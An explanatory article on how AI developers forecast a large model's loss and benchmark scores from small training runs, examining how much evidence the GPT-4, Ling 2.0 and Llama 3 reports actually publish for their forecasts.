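# Developers' unpublished evidence that frontier model performance was predicted from small training runs

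## How small training runs are used to predict a large one

Developers use scaling-law prediction to estimate how well a large AI model will perform before they train it. They train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size of the planned model. Several companies have reported that this worked for their own largest models, but they have not published the supporting numbers. The best-known case is GPT-4, the language model OpenAI announced in March 2023.

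A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A model can have billions of them. A training run works through a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts a test text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2.26 nats means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 10% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1.20 nats means about 30%.

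Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) also uses this approximation. One model in Delphi, a public series from the open research project Marin, has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 7.0 billion tokens. The approximation gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the model card, marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, lists 3 × 10²⁰. The largest run in the series took 10²³ FLOP.

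Developers want a forecast because they can do many small training runs but very few large ones. If parameters and data grow together, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a single run of a model with 1 billion parameters then uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. OpenAI says in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that extensive tuning is not feasible on a very large model, so the settings have to come from smaller ones. A forecast also helps developers check the large run, because a loss well above the predicted curve may mean that something went wrong in training.

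The method came more from measurement than from theory. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues measured how error falls as training data grow, and described a steady decline between an early plateau and a final floor. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported similar curves for images, video and mathematics problems. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues popularised a formula for loss with separate terms for parameters and data, and contradicted Kaplan's group on how to divide compute between the two. According to Lourie and colleagues, later researchers attributed the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how long to warm up the learning rate.

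### From the small runs to the forecast

The developer first fixes a recipe: the model's architecture, the training data, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and rules for how the model's size, the number of tokens, the learning rate and similar settings change as compute grows. All the runs, including the large one, must follow this recipe because the curve describes only models trained with it. Changing the data or optimizer between the smaller and larger runs can put the large model on a different curve.

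A recipe also needs good settings at every size, and small models are more sensitive to them. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them against models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no regular curve appeared. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Poor tuning of the smallest models adds noise and can also bias the forecast. If those models do worse than they should and the larger ones do not, the curve is too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

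Next come the runs themselves. The developer trains each small model to the end and measures its final loss on one fixed text that was not in the training data. That gives a list of pairs, compute and loss. To these pairs the developer fits a formula, most simply

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, L is loss, and a, b and c are numbers that the fit has to find. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches however much compute goes in. There is a reason to expect such a floor, since a text rarely determines its own next word and even a perfect model would sometimes be surprised. Henighan and colleagues interpret c as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability of the text itself, and the first term, the reducible loss, as the distance between the model's probabilities and the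 true ones.

Fitting means searching for the a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the measured points. A simple criterion is the sum of the squared misses. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), the most common criterion for scaling laws is a Huber loss on the logarithms, which squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one bad run has less effect on the curve. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so practitioners start it from many points and keep the best result. The forecast is the fitted curve's value of L at the compute of the large run. The unit of compute doesn't affect the forecast. A developer can set the large run's compute to 1 and express the others as fractions of it, which changes only the fitted value of a.

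### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The large run uses 1 unit of compute, and the true curve has a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1. A small run with a hundred-millionth of the compute (C = 10⁻⁸) ends at a loss of 2.26, and one with a ten-thousandth (C = 10⁻⁴) ends at 1.50. The large run will end at 1.20, of which 1.00 is irreducible.

Now suppose a developer has only the two small runs and assumes there is no floor. The formula becomes a pure power law, L = aC^b, and exactly one such curve passes through both points. The curve fits the data perfectly, but at C = 1 it gives a loss of about 1.00, which is too low by 0.20. That error is as large as the large model's entire reducible loss.

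Two points cannot determine three unknowns, so a curve with almost any other floor fits just as well. The table shows five such curves, all of which pass through 2.26 at 10⁻⁸ and 1.50 at 10⁻⁴.

| Assumed irreducible loss c | Exponent b that results | Loss at C = 10⁻⁶ | Loss at C = 10⁻² | Forecast at C = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.044 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.061 | 1.83 | 1.26 | 1.07 |
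| 0.9 | −0.089 | 1.81 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 1.0 (true) | −0.100 | 1.80 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.1 | −0.115 | 1.78 | 1.34 | 1.24 |

A third small run at 10⁻⁶ would end at 1.80. If repeated runs typically differ by about 0.01, that result would be enough to reject the curve with no floor, which passes through 1.84. It would be much less useful for distinguishing a floor of 0.9 from one of 1.1, since those two curves are only 0.02 apart there.

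Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving the irreducible loss out of a real fit can easily make the exponent look less than half its proper size, much as in the first row of the table. Even when a fit includes this constant, the data may not be enough to estimate it. Henighan and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss for images and video but not for language, and they wrote that even the largest language models of the time did not allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language.

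### How the error grows with distance

The extrapolation ratio is the compute of the predicted run divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. In the example it is 10,000. Errors in the exponent and the floor both grow with this ratio, but in different ways.

A small error in the fitted exponent has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If the floor is known and the curve is right at the largest small run, an error of 0.01 in the exponent puts the forecast of the reducible loss off by a factor of R^0.01, where R is the extrapolation ratio. That is about 5% at a ratio of 100 and about 10% at 10,000. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the general rule that this uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. In the invented case, a 10% error in the reducible loss is 0.02 nats.

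The floor, c, is a harder problem. As the ratio grows, the reducible part of the loss shrinks and the forecast approaches c, so almost all of any error in c carries over into the forecast. In the table, the curves with floors of 0.9 and 1.1 are 0.04 apart at a ratio of 100 and 0.07 apart at 10,000. They would be 0.13 apart at a ratio of 100 million, and the gap would approach 0.20 as the ratio grew further. The floor is also hard to estimate from small runs, because most of them lie where the curve is still falling steeply. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on independent samples of small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, and their estimates of the irreducible loss were very different. The group concluded that such estimates are unreliable until the curve has begun to flatten.

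The two errors are also related. According to *Skaling* (2026), the data constrain the floor only weakly, and the other coefficients shift to compensate for a wrong value, as the exponent does in the second column of the table. A curve can therefore fit the data well even if its floor is wrong.

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much predictions can differ between curves that fit the same data almost equally well. On synthetic data, they found two power-law-plus-constant curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the two differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four sets of real training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that second spread arises because the standard search stops short of the best fit. The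 formula used there was also more flexible, with five unknowns instead of three.

These are ratios of compute, and they look worse than the corresponding errors in loss. Near the floor, the curve is so flat that a small reduction in loss takes far more compute. On the invented curve, getting from 1.20 down to 1.13 takes about 74 times as much. So a forecast can be close in nats and still be a poor guide to how much compute a target would need. A percentage error also depends on what it is measured against. A forecast of 1.24 for a true loss of 1.20 is off by about 3% of the total loss, but by about 20% of the part that training can still reduce.

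### Fits, held-out tests and preregistered predictions

If a chart shows the large model exactly on the curve, its meaning depends on when the developer drew the curve and which data they used.

If the fit included the large run, the chart shows that the formula can describe all the runs together, but not that anyone could have predicted the large run from the small ones.

In a held-out test, the developer leaves the large run out of the fit and then compares it with the curve. This tests extrapolation directly, and researchers outside language modelling use it too. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a formula to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and compared it with five models trained afterwards, at up to 113 times that compute. The largest error was 0.66%. Held-out tests are weaker when the result is already known, as in a backtest, where someone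 leaves old results for large models out of the fit and predicts them from smaller ones. Whoever does the fitting still chooses the formula, the floor and which small runs to discard as faulty. In the invented example, a developer who knew that the large run had ended at 1.07 could set the floor to 0.5 and report an exact prediction, and one who knew that it had ended at 1.24 could do the same with a floor of 1.1. This can happen without any dishonesty if the developer keeps adjusting the fit until it looks right.

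A preregistered prediction removes that freedom, because the developer records it before the result is known, with a date that others can verify. A forecast that a company files internally, as OpenAI says it did for some of GPT-4's scores, protects the company from fooling itself, but outsiders have to take the date on trust. A preregistered forecast can legitimately use early results from the large run, but this makes it easier than a forecast from small runs alone. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) froze a forecast on 25 August 2026 for a public training run of a model with about 535 billion parameters, and their inputs included five measurements from the first 3.84% of that run. The number of forecasts also matters, because a developer who registers ten and publishes only the two that came true has given very little evidence that it can predict reliably.

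A claim is auditable if it comes with enough data for an outsider to recompute it and check whether it is wrong, regardless of whether it was made before or after the large run. For a loss forecast, that means at least the formula, the fitting procedure, and the compute and final loss of the large run and every small run, including any small runs the developer left out of the fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2025 survey of scaling-law papers, which found that researchers often leave out details of the fitting procedure, including their formulas, optimizers and starting points.

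How much an outsider can check also depends on what the developer releases. With a table of losses, an outsider can redo the fit but has to trust the numbers. With the trained models, they can measure the losses again, and with the data and code they can repeat a small run from the beginning. Marin's Delphi series allows all of this. According to marin-community, the project registered its forecast for the largest run in advance and has released the trained models, the numbers behind every chart (with each row linked to its run's log), and the programs that rebuild the training data from public sources.

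## What the GPT-4 report claims, shows and leaves out

OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after the model finished training. About two of its roughly one hundred pages, under the heading "Predictable Scaling", deal with two forecasts. One is of GPT-4's loss on a private collection of code, based on training runs that used at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The other is of its score on part of a public programming test, based on runs that used at most a thousandth. A common summary, that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from a thousandth of the compute, mixes up the two by combining the loss forecast with the compute ratio for the programming test.

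### The loss forecast

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law plus a constant, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of smaller models it had trained with the same methodology, then extending the curve to GPT-4. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results from that run. OpenAI wanted to check that its training methods behaved as expected at scale. It writes that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but gives no figure for the error.

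The test text was a dataset derived from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI chose it because it is large, convenient and absent from the training data. Absence matters because a model can score well on text it has memorised, and a developer that trains on much of the internet has trouble finding good text the model has never seen. *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood's notes on a later OpenAI model, quotes staff from a company discussion who still regarded the internal codebase as their best held-out text. One of them mentioned a standing joke that a model *is* its loss on the company's code repository. The choice was sensible for OpenAI, but it means that nobody outside the company can measure the same loss on any other model.

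The test is also narrow because the report includes no matching forecast for ordinary prose. A curve that fits one company's code may not fit other text equally well.

The graph of the result plots loss, in bits per word, against training compute on a logarithmic axis scaled so that GPT-4 sits at 1. A bit is about 0.69 nats, but readers cannot convert the values into loss per token because OpenAI does not define a "word" of code. Dots mark the smaller runs, a dotted line marks the curve fitted to them, and GPT-4's dot lies on the line at the far right.

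*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) extracted the points from the image and gives a range from about 10⁻¹⁰ of GPT-4's compute to 1. If the largest small run used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the fit covers about six powers of ten and the forecast extends across another four. The same paper puts GPT-4's compute above a million petaflop-hours, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and estimates that one H100 chip does roughly a petaflop-hour of work in an hour. Even if GPT-4 took ten times that minimum, a run at 10⁻¹⁰ of its compute would occupy a single H100 for only a few seconds. Runs that small make the curve look longer but provide little information about the floor c.

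### What "at most 10,000x less" means

OpenAI says that the smaller models used "at most 10,000x less compute than GPT-4", which can be read in two ways. Taken literally, it means that every model in the fit used at least a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and some could have used much more than that. The fit could then have included a run with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, which would make the forecast far less remarkable. The phrase could also mean that no model in the fit used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

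The literal reading can't be right, because the graph includes runs around ten billion times smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI's abstract also supports the other reading, with the unambiguous statement that the company predicted some aspects of performance from models with "no more than 1/1,000th" of GPT-4's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* likewise takes the phrase to mean at most one ten-thousandth.

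The exact extrapolation ratio is harder to establish. The largest of the small runs appears around the axis label for one ten-thousandth, with a wide gap between it and GPT-4. But the labels are a factor of 100 apart and the dots are unnumbered. Misreading a dot's position by a tenth of the distance between labels would change the ratio by a factor of about 1.6, from 10,000 to 16,000 or 6,300. An error of that size would hardly change how anyone judges the forecast. "About 10,000" is a fair reading of the graph, and OpenAI published nothing that would allow a more precise one.

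In its launch post, *GPT-4*, OpenAI dropped "at most" and wrote that the models used 10,000 times less compute. That wording is easier to understand, but it describes only the largest of them.

### The HumanEval forecast

HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021. A model writes a function for each problem, and a program runs the function against prepared tests. In its report, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a score of 67%. The top score now listed on CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark scores, is 97.3%.

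OpenAI did not publish a forecast of that 67%. It predicted a less familiar quantity, the mean log pass rate, on selected groups of problems. A pass rate is the share of a model's sampled answers to one problem that are correct. To get the mean log pass rate, one takes the logarithm of each problem's pass rate and averages over the problems. Since pass rates are at most 1, the result is negative or zero. OpenAI reversed the sign and reported an approximate power law:

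−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

Here P is a group of problems, E_P is the average over that group, C is compute, and α and k are positive constants to be fitted. The left-hand side shrinks towards zero as the model improves.

If compute is scaled so that GPT-4's is 1, α is the forecast for GPT-4. In an invented example where α is 0.3 and k is 0.2, the formula gives 4.75 at a millionth of GPT-4's compute, 1.19 at a thousandth and 0.30 for GPT-4. These values correspond to geometric mean pass rates of about 0.9%, 30% and 74%. The forecast is fairly sensitive to k. If the curve is right at a thousandth of the compute but k is 0.05 too low or too high, the predicted pass rate for GPT-4 is 65% or 81%, respectively.

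Unlike the loss formula, this one has no floor, so it has two unknowns instead of three. That makes it harder for very different curves to fit the same small runs. But it also implies that with enough compute the model would solve every problem in the group every time, even one with bad wording or a faulty test.

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives the hardest problems far more influence than averaging the pass rates themselves. For example, pass rates of 90%, 50% and 1% have an ordinary average of 47% and a geometric average, which corresponds to the mean log, of 17%. If the last rate rises to 10%, the ordinary average rises to 50% and the geometric average to 36%. An accurate forecast of the mean log pass rate therefore doesn't give the score people usually quote for HumanEval, although a developer with a forecast for every problem could calculate both.

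### Which problems counted

A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one takes a very large number of samples to measure. OpenAI therefore used only a set of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once, given a large budget of samples. It conjectured that the power law holds for all HumanEval problems, including those it could not measure.

This rule can introduce a small bias. Suppose a small model's true pass rate on a problem is one in a thousand and the developer samples a thousand answers. There is a 37% chance that none is correct, and then either the problem or the model is dropped. Otherwise, the measured pass rate averages about 1.6 in a thousand. This makes weak models look better than they are, so the fitted curve is too flat and the forecast for the large model is too low. Sampling more answers reduces the bias, but OpenAI does not say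 how many it sampled.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models performed. OpenAI notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, and grouping smooths this out. The report has a graph for only one of the six groups, the third easiest, which contains 23 problems, or 14% of the full set.

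OpenAI describes the forecast for that group as very accurate and presents the group as one where it could measure the log pass rate well for several smaller models. That criterion is reasonable, because small models hardly ever succeed in harder groups and may have little room left to improve in the easiest. But OpenAI does not say whether it picked this group before or after seeing GPT-4's results. If it picked the best-looking of six graphs, that graph is likely to make the method look more accurate than it is, even if the method works. OpenAI partly addresses this concern by reporting that the forecasts for the other five groups did almost as well, but it gives no numbers or graphs for them.

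The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI offers no explanation. One possibility is that the formula has no floor. When pass rates are close to 100%, the quantity it predicts is nearly equal to the failure rate, so a prediction of 99.5% and a result of 98% differ by a factor of four on this scale, though few users would notice the difference. Another is that some problems were placed in the easiest group because the smaller models happened to do unusually well on them, and that luck would not carry over to GPT-4. Either explanation would make the miss fairly harmless, but OpenAI doesn't give its size, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was something more serious.

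The private codebase's main advantage over HumanEval is that it was not in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI checked that data for overlap with public tests and estimated that it contained a quarter of HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the remaining problems and 67% overall, so the overlap probably did not inflate the total by much. OpenAI did not publish a similar comparison for the 23 problems in the graph.

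### When OpenAI made the forecasts

The two forecasts also differ in timing. OpenAI writes that it "registered" its HumanEval predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. It says it predicted the loss shortly after the run started. So OpenAI does not claim to have completed either forecast before training began, though it says that neither used results from the GPT-4 run.

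"Registered" usually suggests a record that other people can consult. OpenAI names no registry, gives no date and did not publish the document, so the HumanEval forecast is not a preregistered prediction in the full sense. The wording also does not rule out choices made during the training run. OpenAI could have used only old data and still chosen the formula, the groups and the exclusions while the large model's early results were known inside the company. Nothing in the report suggests that this happened, and a copy of the registered document would largely settle whether it did.

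| | Loss forecast | HumanEval forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Final loss, in bits per word | Mean log pass rate |
| Test material | Private dataset from OpenAI's codebase | 149 public Python problems in six groups; the graph covers 23 |
| Largest small run, relative to GPT-4 | About 1/10,000 of the compute | At most 1/1,000 of the compute |
| Formula | aC^b + c | αC^(−k) |
| Timing | Shortly after the run started | Before the run ended |
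| Inputs | No partial results from the run | Only information from before the run |
| Miss that OpenAI reports | None | GPT-4 below the forecast on the easiest group |

### How the two forecasts became one

The GPT-4 report's abstract says that OpenAI predicted "some aspects of GPT-4's performance" from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. This is accurate for the loss prediction too, which used models with at most a ten-thousandth. But a reader who knows that scaling laws are usually about loss will naturally assume that OpenAI predicted loss across a factor of only 1,000.

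The 1,000-fold compute ratio understates the reach of the loss forecast, which covered a ratio of about 10,000. But the word "performance" can overstate the evidence on capabilities, because it suggests what the model can do in general, while OpenAI's evidence concerns one unusual score on one type of short programming task. Saying that OpenAI predicted "performance" or "capabilities" at a ratio of 10,000 overstates the evidence further, because OpenAI reported no capability forecast at that ratio.

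In a lecture at MIT in autumn 2024, the computer scientist Phillip Isola showed both graphs and said he was not entirely sure what the compute axis measured. (It is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's.) He told students that developers do their design work at a thousandth of the final scale, "or maybe in this case, it's 10,000". He also presented the loss curve as a tool OpenAI used to choose how to train GPT-4, by drawing such curves for many candidate designs and picking the best. Developers do use scaling laws this way, and OpenAI may have too, but the report has only one curve for loss and doesn't compare designs. The report's forecast cannot have guided the initial design, because OpenAI made it after the run had started.

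### What OpenAI said it could not predict

OpenAI acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The task tests whether a model can judge a decision by what the person knew at the time. For example, someone might accept a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and then win. Accepting the bet was still a bad decision, but a model that judges by the outcome will call it a good one.

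In OpenAI's graph, accuracy on this task falls as its earlier models get larger, but GPT-4 gets nearly everything right. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI adds that other researchers had recently found a similar reversal.

OpenAI was candid in including the Hindsight Neglect example, but it doesn't say that it tried to predict GPT-4's accuracy on that task, so the example isn't a record of a failed forecast. It also doesn't say how many other capabilities it considered, so readers can't tell whether the rare exception is this task or the HumanEval groups. The two results are compatible because average performance on HumanEval had already been improving steadily across the small models, and the forecast continued that improvement. On Hindsight Neglect the trend changed, and nothing in the earlier scores showed where it would.

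### What is missing

The report's most basic omission is the size of its forecast errors. OpenAI calls its forecasts accurate but never gives a predicted value beside an observed one. The loss graph is a poor substitute, because its vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word and GPT-4 is near the bottom. A dot that covers 2% of that height could hide a miss of 0.05 bits in either direction. A miss of that size might matter, because *Logarithmic-time Schedules* estimated from the graph that the loss can't fall below about 0.92 bits, which leaves GPT-4 with only a few tenths of a bit of reducible loss.

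OpenAI gives no range of uncertainty for its predictions either, and the dotted lines in the two graphs have no bands around them. The range matters because a company that predicts 1.20 and gets 1.21 knows its method well if its margin of error was 0.01, but the same result owes a good deal to luck if the margin was really 0.20.

The report also omits the coefficients (a, b and c for loss, and α and k for each group of HumanEval problems) and a table of the size, data, compute and result of each small run. The graphs show the runs that OpenAI chose to plot, but not whether it trained others and discarded them. OpenAI says the small models used the same methodology as GPT-4, but does not describe that methodology.

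The GPT-4 report omits the absolute amount of compute used in training. Anyone with the exact losses and exact fractions of GPT-4's compute could still repeat the fit, but without the absolute figure an outsider can't train a comparable small model or compare the efficiency of OpenAI's methods with that of other developers' methods.

OpenAI also withheld the test text, the trained models and the registered document, so outsiders could not verify the numbers even if OpenAI published all of them.

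Most importantly for judging the method's reliability, OpenAI does not report how many of its forecasts failed. It introduces HumanEval as one of the more interpretable measures it had developed methods to predict, but reports no results for others. In its launch post, OpenAI calls GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. This means the company had only one such success at the time, and leaves open whether it had tried to predict earlier models' performance and missed. The post describes GPT-3.5, trained a year before, as a test run that exposed bugs, but does not compare its results with a forecast.

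### Reasons for withholding, and two promises

OpenAI withholds GPT-4's architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It does not separately explain why it left out the details of the forecasts.

Competition and safety explain some of the omissions better than others. Competitors could learn a lot about how OpenAI divides its compute from a full table of the small runs, with model sizes and token counts. If rapid progress by many developers is dangerous, the same table would raise a safety concern. The internal codebase is confidential for obvious reasons. But OpenAI had already shown the losses and relative compute of the small runs in a graph, so a table of those points would have given competitors little that they could not work out from the graph. The percentage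 error of each forecast would have revealed even less. OpenAI could also have published the registered HumanEval predictions after the run, with any sensitive details removed. Neither competition nor safety explains these last three omissions very well. A lack of interest in documenting the forecasts for outsiders would also explain them.

OpenAI said it planned to refine its methods and to register predictions for various capabilities before it starts training large models. This would be broader and stricter than what it did for GPT-4, when it registered predictions for one benchmark, HumanEval, and said only that it had done so before training ended. OpenAI did not say where it would register future predictions, whether it would make them public, or whether it would report the ones that turned out wrong, so it could keep this commitment with a private file.

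OpenAI's other promise was to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing of its technology. Neither statement mentions the forecasts, and such advisers would not necessarily check whether a forecast was made before the result was known. OpenAI named no third parties in this passage and set no date.

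## What other developers have claimed, and how much they published

Developers other than OpenAI have also reported predicting the performance of large models from small ones. Some of them released the large model, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-4. A released model is of limited help to an outsider checking the forecast, because it does not include the small runs or a record of when the developer made the forecast.

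Some statements only resemble forecasts. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes fitting a scaling law to a series of small models to work out how much compute the company's new training recipe needs for a given level of performance. Meta concludes that the recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed. This compares two recipes but does not give a loss or score that a particular large run should reach, so there is no prediction to check against a finished model.

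### Ling-1T: an error figure without a forecast

Ling-1T is a trillion-parameter language model from the Chinese laboratory Inclusion AI. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters (51 billion) for each token. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how Inclusion AI's Ling Team used small training runs to design the model.

The team first searched for the best learning rate and batch size at each level of compute, using nearly a thousand runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and fitted power laws to the results. It fitted similar formulas for dividing compute between parameters and data, and used more than 300 models to study how the design of the experts affects efficiency. The team uses all these formulas in what it calls a wind tunnel, a standard set of five training runs with models of 500 million to 8 billion parameters. To test a proposed change, it compares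 loss with and without the change at several sizes and checks whether any advantage lasts as compute grows.

The team writes that this procedure lets it predict final training loss "to within an error of 0.01". This is more specific than OpenAI's "high accuracy", but the team doesn't say which model it applies to. It could be the largest of the five small runs, predicted from the other four, or Ling-1T itself, which would be far more impressive. In describing the wind tunnel, the team doesn't compare a predicted loss for Ling-1T with the observed one.

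On the invented curve used earlier, lowering the loss from 1.20 to 1.19 takes about 1.7 times as much compute, so an error of 0.01 could hide a substantial difference in efficiency between two designs. Such an error matters less for the wind tunnel's main purpose, comparing designs, because it cancels out if it affects both designs equally.

The extrapolation ratio is also uncertain. The team writes of extending its findings to more than 100 times the compute, and elsewhere of 100 times, but its compute figures imply a much larger ratio. The five runs together used 35% as much compute as training a smaller model, Ling-mini-2.0, on 400 billion tokens. That model uses 1.4 billion parameters per token, so by the usual approximation the five runs took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. Ling-1T trained on 20 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as all five runs combined.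 The figure of 100 may refer to parameters, since a trillion is 125 times 8 billion.

The Ling researchers made a narrower claim that was easier to prove wrong. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), they predicted that one mixture-of-experts design would be more than seven times as compute-efficient as an ordinary model at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a pilot model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token and an ordinary one with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The pilot model reached a lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. If the advantage had been only fivefold, the ordinary model should have reached the lower loss. The test supports the lower limit of seven, but it is weak evidence of the formula's precision because it doesn't show how far above seven the advantage was.

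### Llama 3: a benchmark forecast with open weights

Meta gives a much fuller account in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta based its predictions on runs of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters.

Meta used small training runs to decide how large its flagship model should be. At each level of compute, it trained models of several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took the lowest point as the best size. It then fitted a power law relating compute to the best number of training tokens, N*(C) = A·C^α, with A = 0.29 and α = 0.53. Meta reports that this gives 16.55 trillion tokens and 402 billion parameters for the flagship's compute. It settled on 15.6 trillion tokens and 405 billion parameters after finding that the curves get flatter around the minimum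 as compute grows, so a small departure from the best size has little effect on the loss.

Because Meta published the coefficients, anyone can repeat the last step, but the result doesn't match Meta's figure. With A = 0.29 and α = 0.53, the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens. Ordinary rounding can't explain the whole difference, because even the largest values that round to those coefficients give only 14.3 trillion. An exponent of about 0.538, truncated to two decimals rather than rounded, would explain it. Two decimals are too few for an exponent applied to a number as large as 10²⁵. The mismatch is probably a reporting error rather than a flaw in the model's design, and outsiders could find it only because Meta published the formula.

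Nobody can say whether 402 billion parameters was really the best size, since that would require training several flagships. The benchmark forecast is easier to judge. It concerns ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and Meta made it in two steps:

1. Meta measured how much probability each small model gave to the correct answers, expressed as a normalised negative log-likelihood. It fitted a straight line relating this to training compute and extended the line to the flagship.
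2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the same log-likelihood to accuracy, and read off the accuracy that corresponds to the value from the first step.

The reason for the indirect approach is that small models often score close to chance on a multiple-choice test, even while the probability they give to the right answer rises steadily. A curve fitted to accuracy alone would then show little trend.

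The first step used only the small runs and extrapolated by a factor of 3,800 in compute, a little less than the "four orders of magnitude" that Meta mentions. For the second step, Meta added models from its previous generation, Llama 2, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute, so the forecast didn't rest only on runs thousands of times smaller. Llama 2 also had different training data and a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so Meta had to assume that the link between log-likelihood and accuracy was the same in both generations.

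Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it only slightly underestimated the flagship's performance. It shows the result in a graph but gives no figure for the error. ARC Challenge was also a fairly easy benchmark by then. After fine-tuning, the flagship scored 96.9% and the version with 70 billion parameters scored 94.8%, both close to the maximum. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a large error in log-likelihood changes accuracy only slightly. On a hypothetical curve that rises from 25% to 100%, the same small error changes accuracy about five times as much at the midpoint as it does at 96%. A forecast for a test on which the flagship scored 60% would have been more informative, but Meta shows no forecasts for other benchmarks.

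Meta also does not give a date for the forecast. It writes that the method makes it possible to predict the score before training begins, but does not say that it recorded this prediction before training began.

### What open weights make checkable

Meta released the flagship's weights (its trained parameter values) from before and after fine-tuning. An outsider with enough hardware can run ARC Challenge on the model and check its final score and the probability it gives to each correct answer. They can also test much of the forecast's second step, the relationship between log-likelihood and accuracy, because the Llama 2 models and the smaller Llama 3 models are public.

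Outsiders can't check the first step because Meta did not release the small runs. The public Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters can't replace them, because Meta trained those models for much longer than is optimal for their compute, which puts them on a different curve. The weights also don't show when Meta made the forecast, or whether it made others that failed.

Ling-1T's open weights are even less help in checking Inclusion AI's claim, which is about loss on training text that includes proprietary web data. An outsider can measure the model's loss on other text, but has no forecast to compare it with. OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 is easier to examine, even though the model's weights are secret, because OpenAI's graph at least shows the small runs and the large one together.

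The table orders the claims roughly from least to most checkable.

| Claim | Predicted quantity | Extrapolation ratio | Timing of the forecast | Reported error | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ling 2.0 | Final training loss, model unspecified | Over 100 according to the team; over 5,000 by its cost figures | Not stated | Within 0.01 | Ling-1T weights, example curves |
| GPT-4, loss | Final loss on private code | About 10,000 | Shortly after the run started | No figure | Graph of the runs |
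| GPT-4, HumanEval | Mean log pass rate on groups of problems | At least 1,000 | Before the run ended | No figure; one group below forecast | Graph for one of six groups |
| Ling pilot model | Compute advantage of more than 7 times | Not stated | Before the test run, according to the team | None; the result met the lower limit | Sizes and token counts of both test models |
| Llama 3 405B | Accuracy on ARC Challenge | 3,800 for log-likelihood; about 50 for the link to accuracy | No date | "Slightly" too low | Weights of the large model, graphs, range of small runs |
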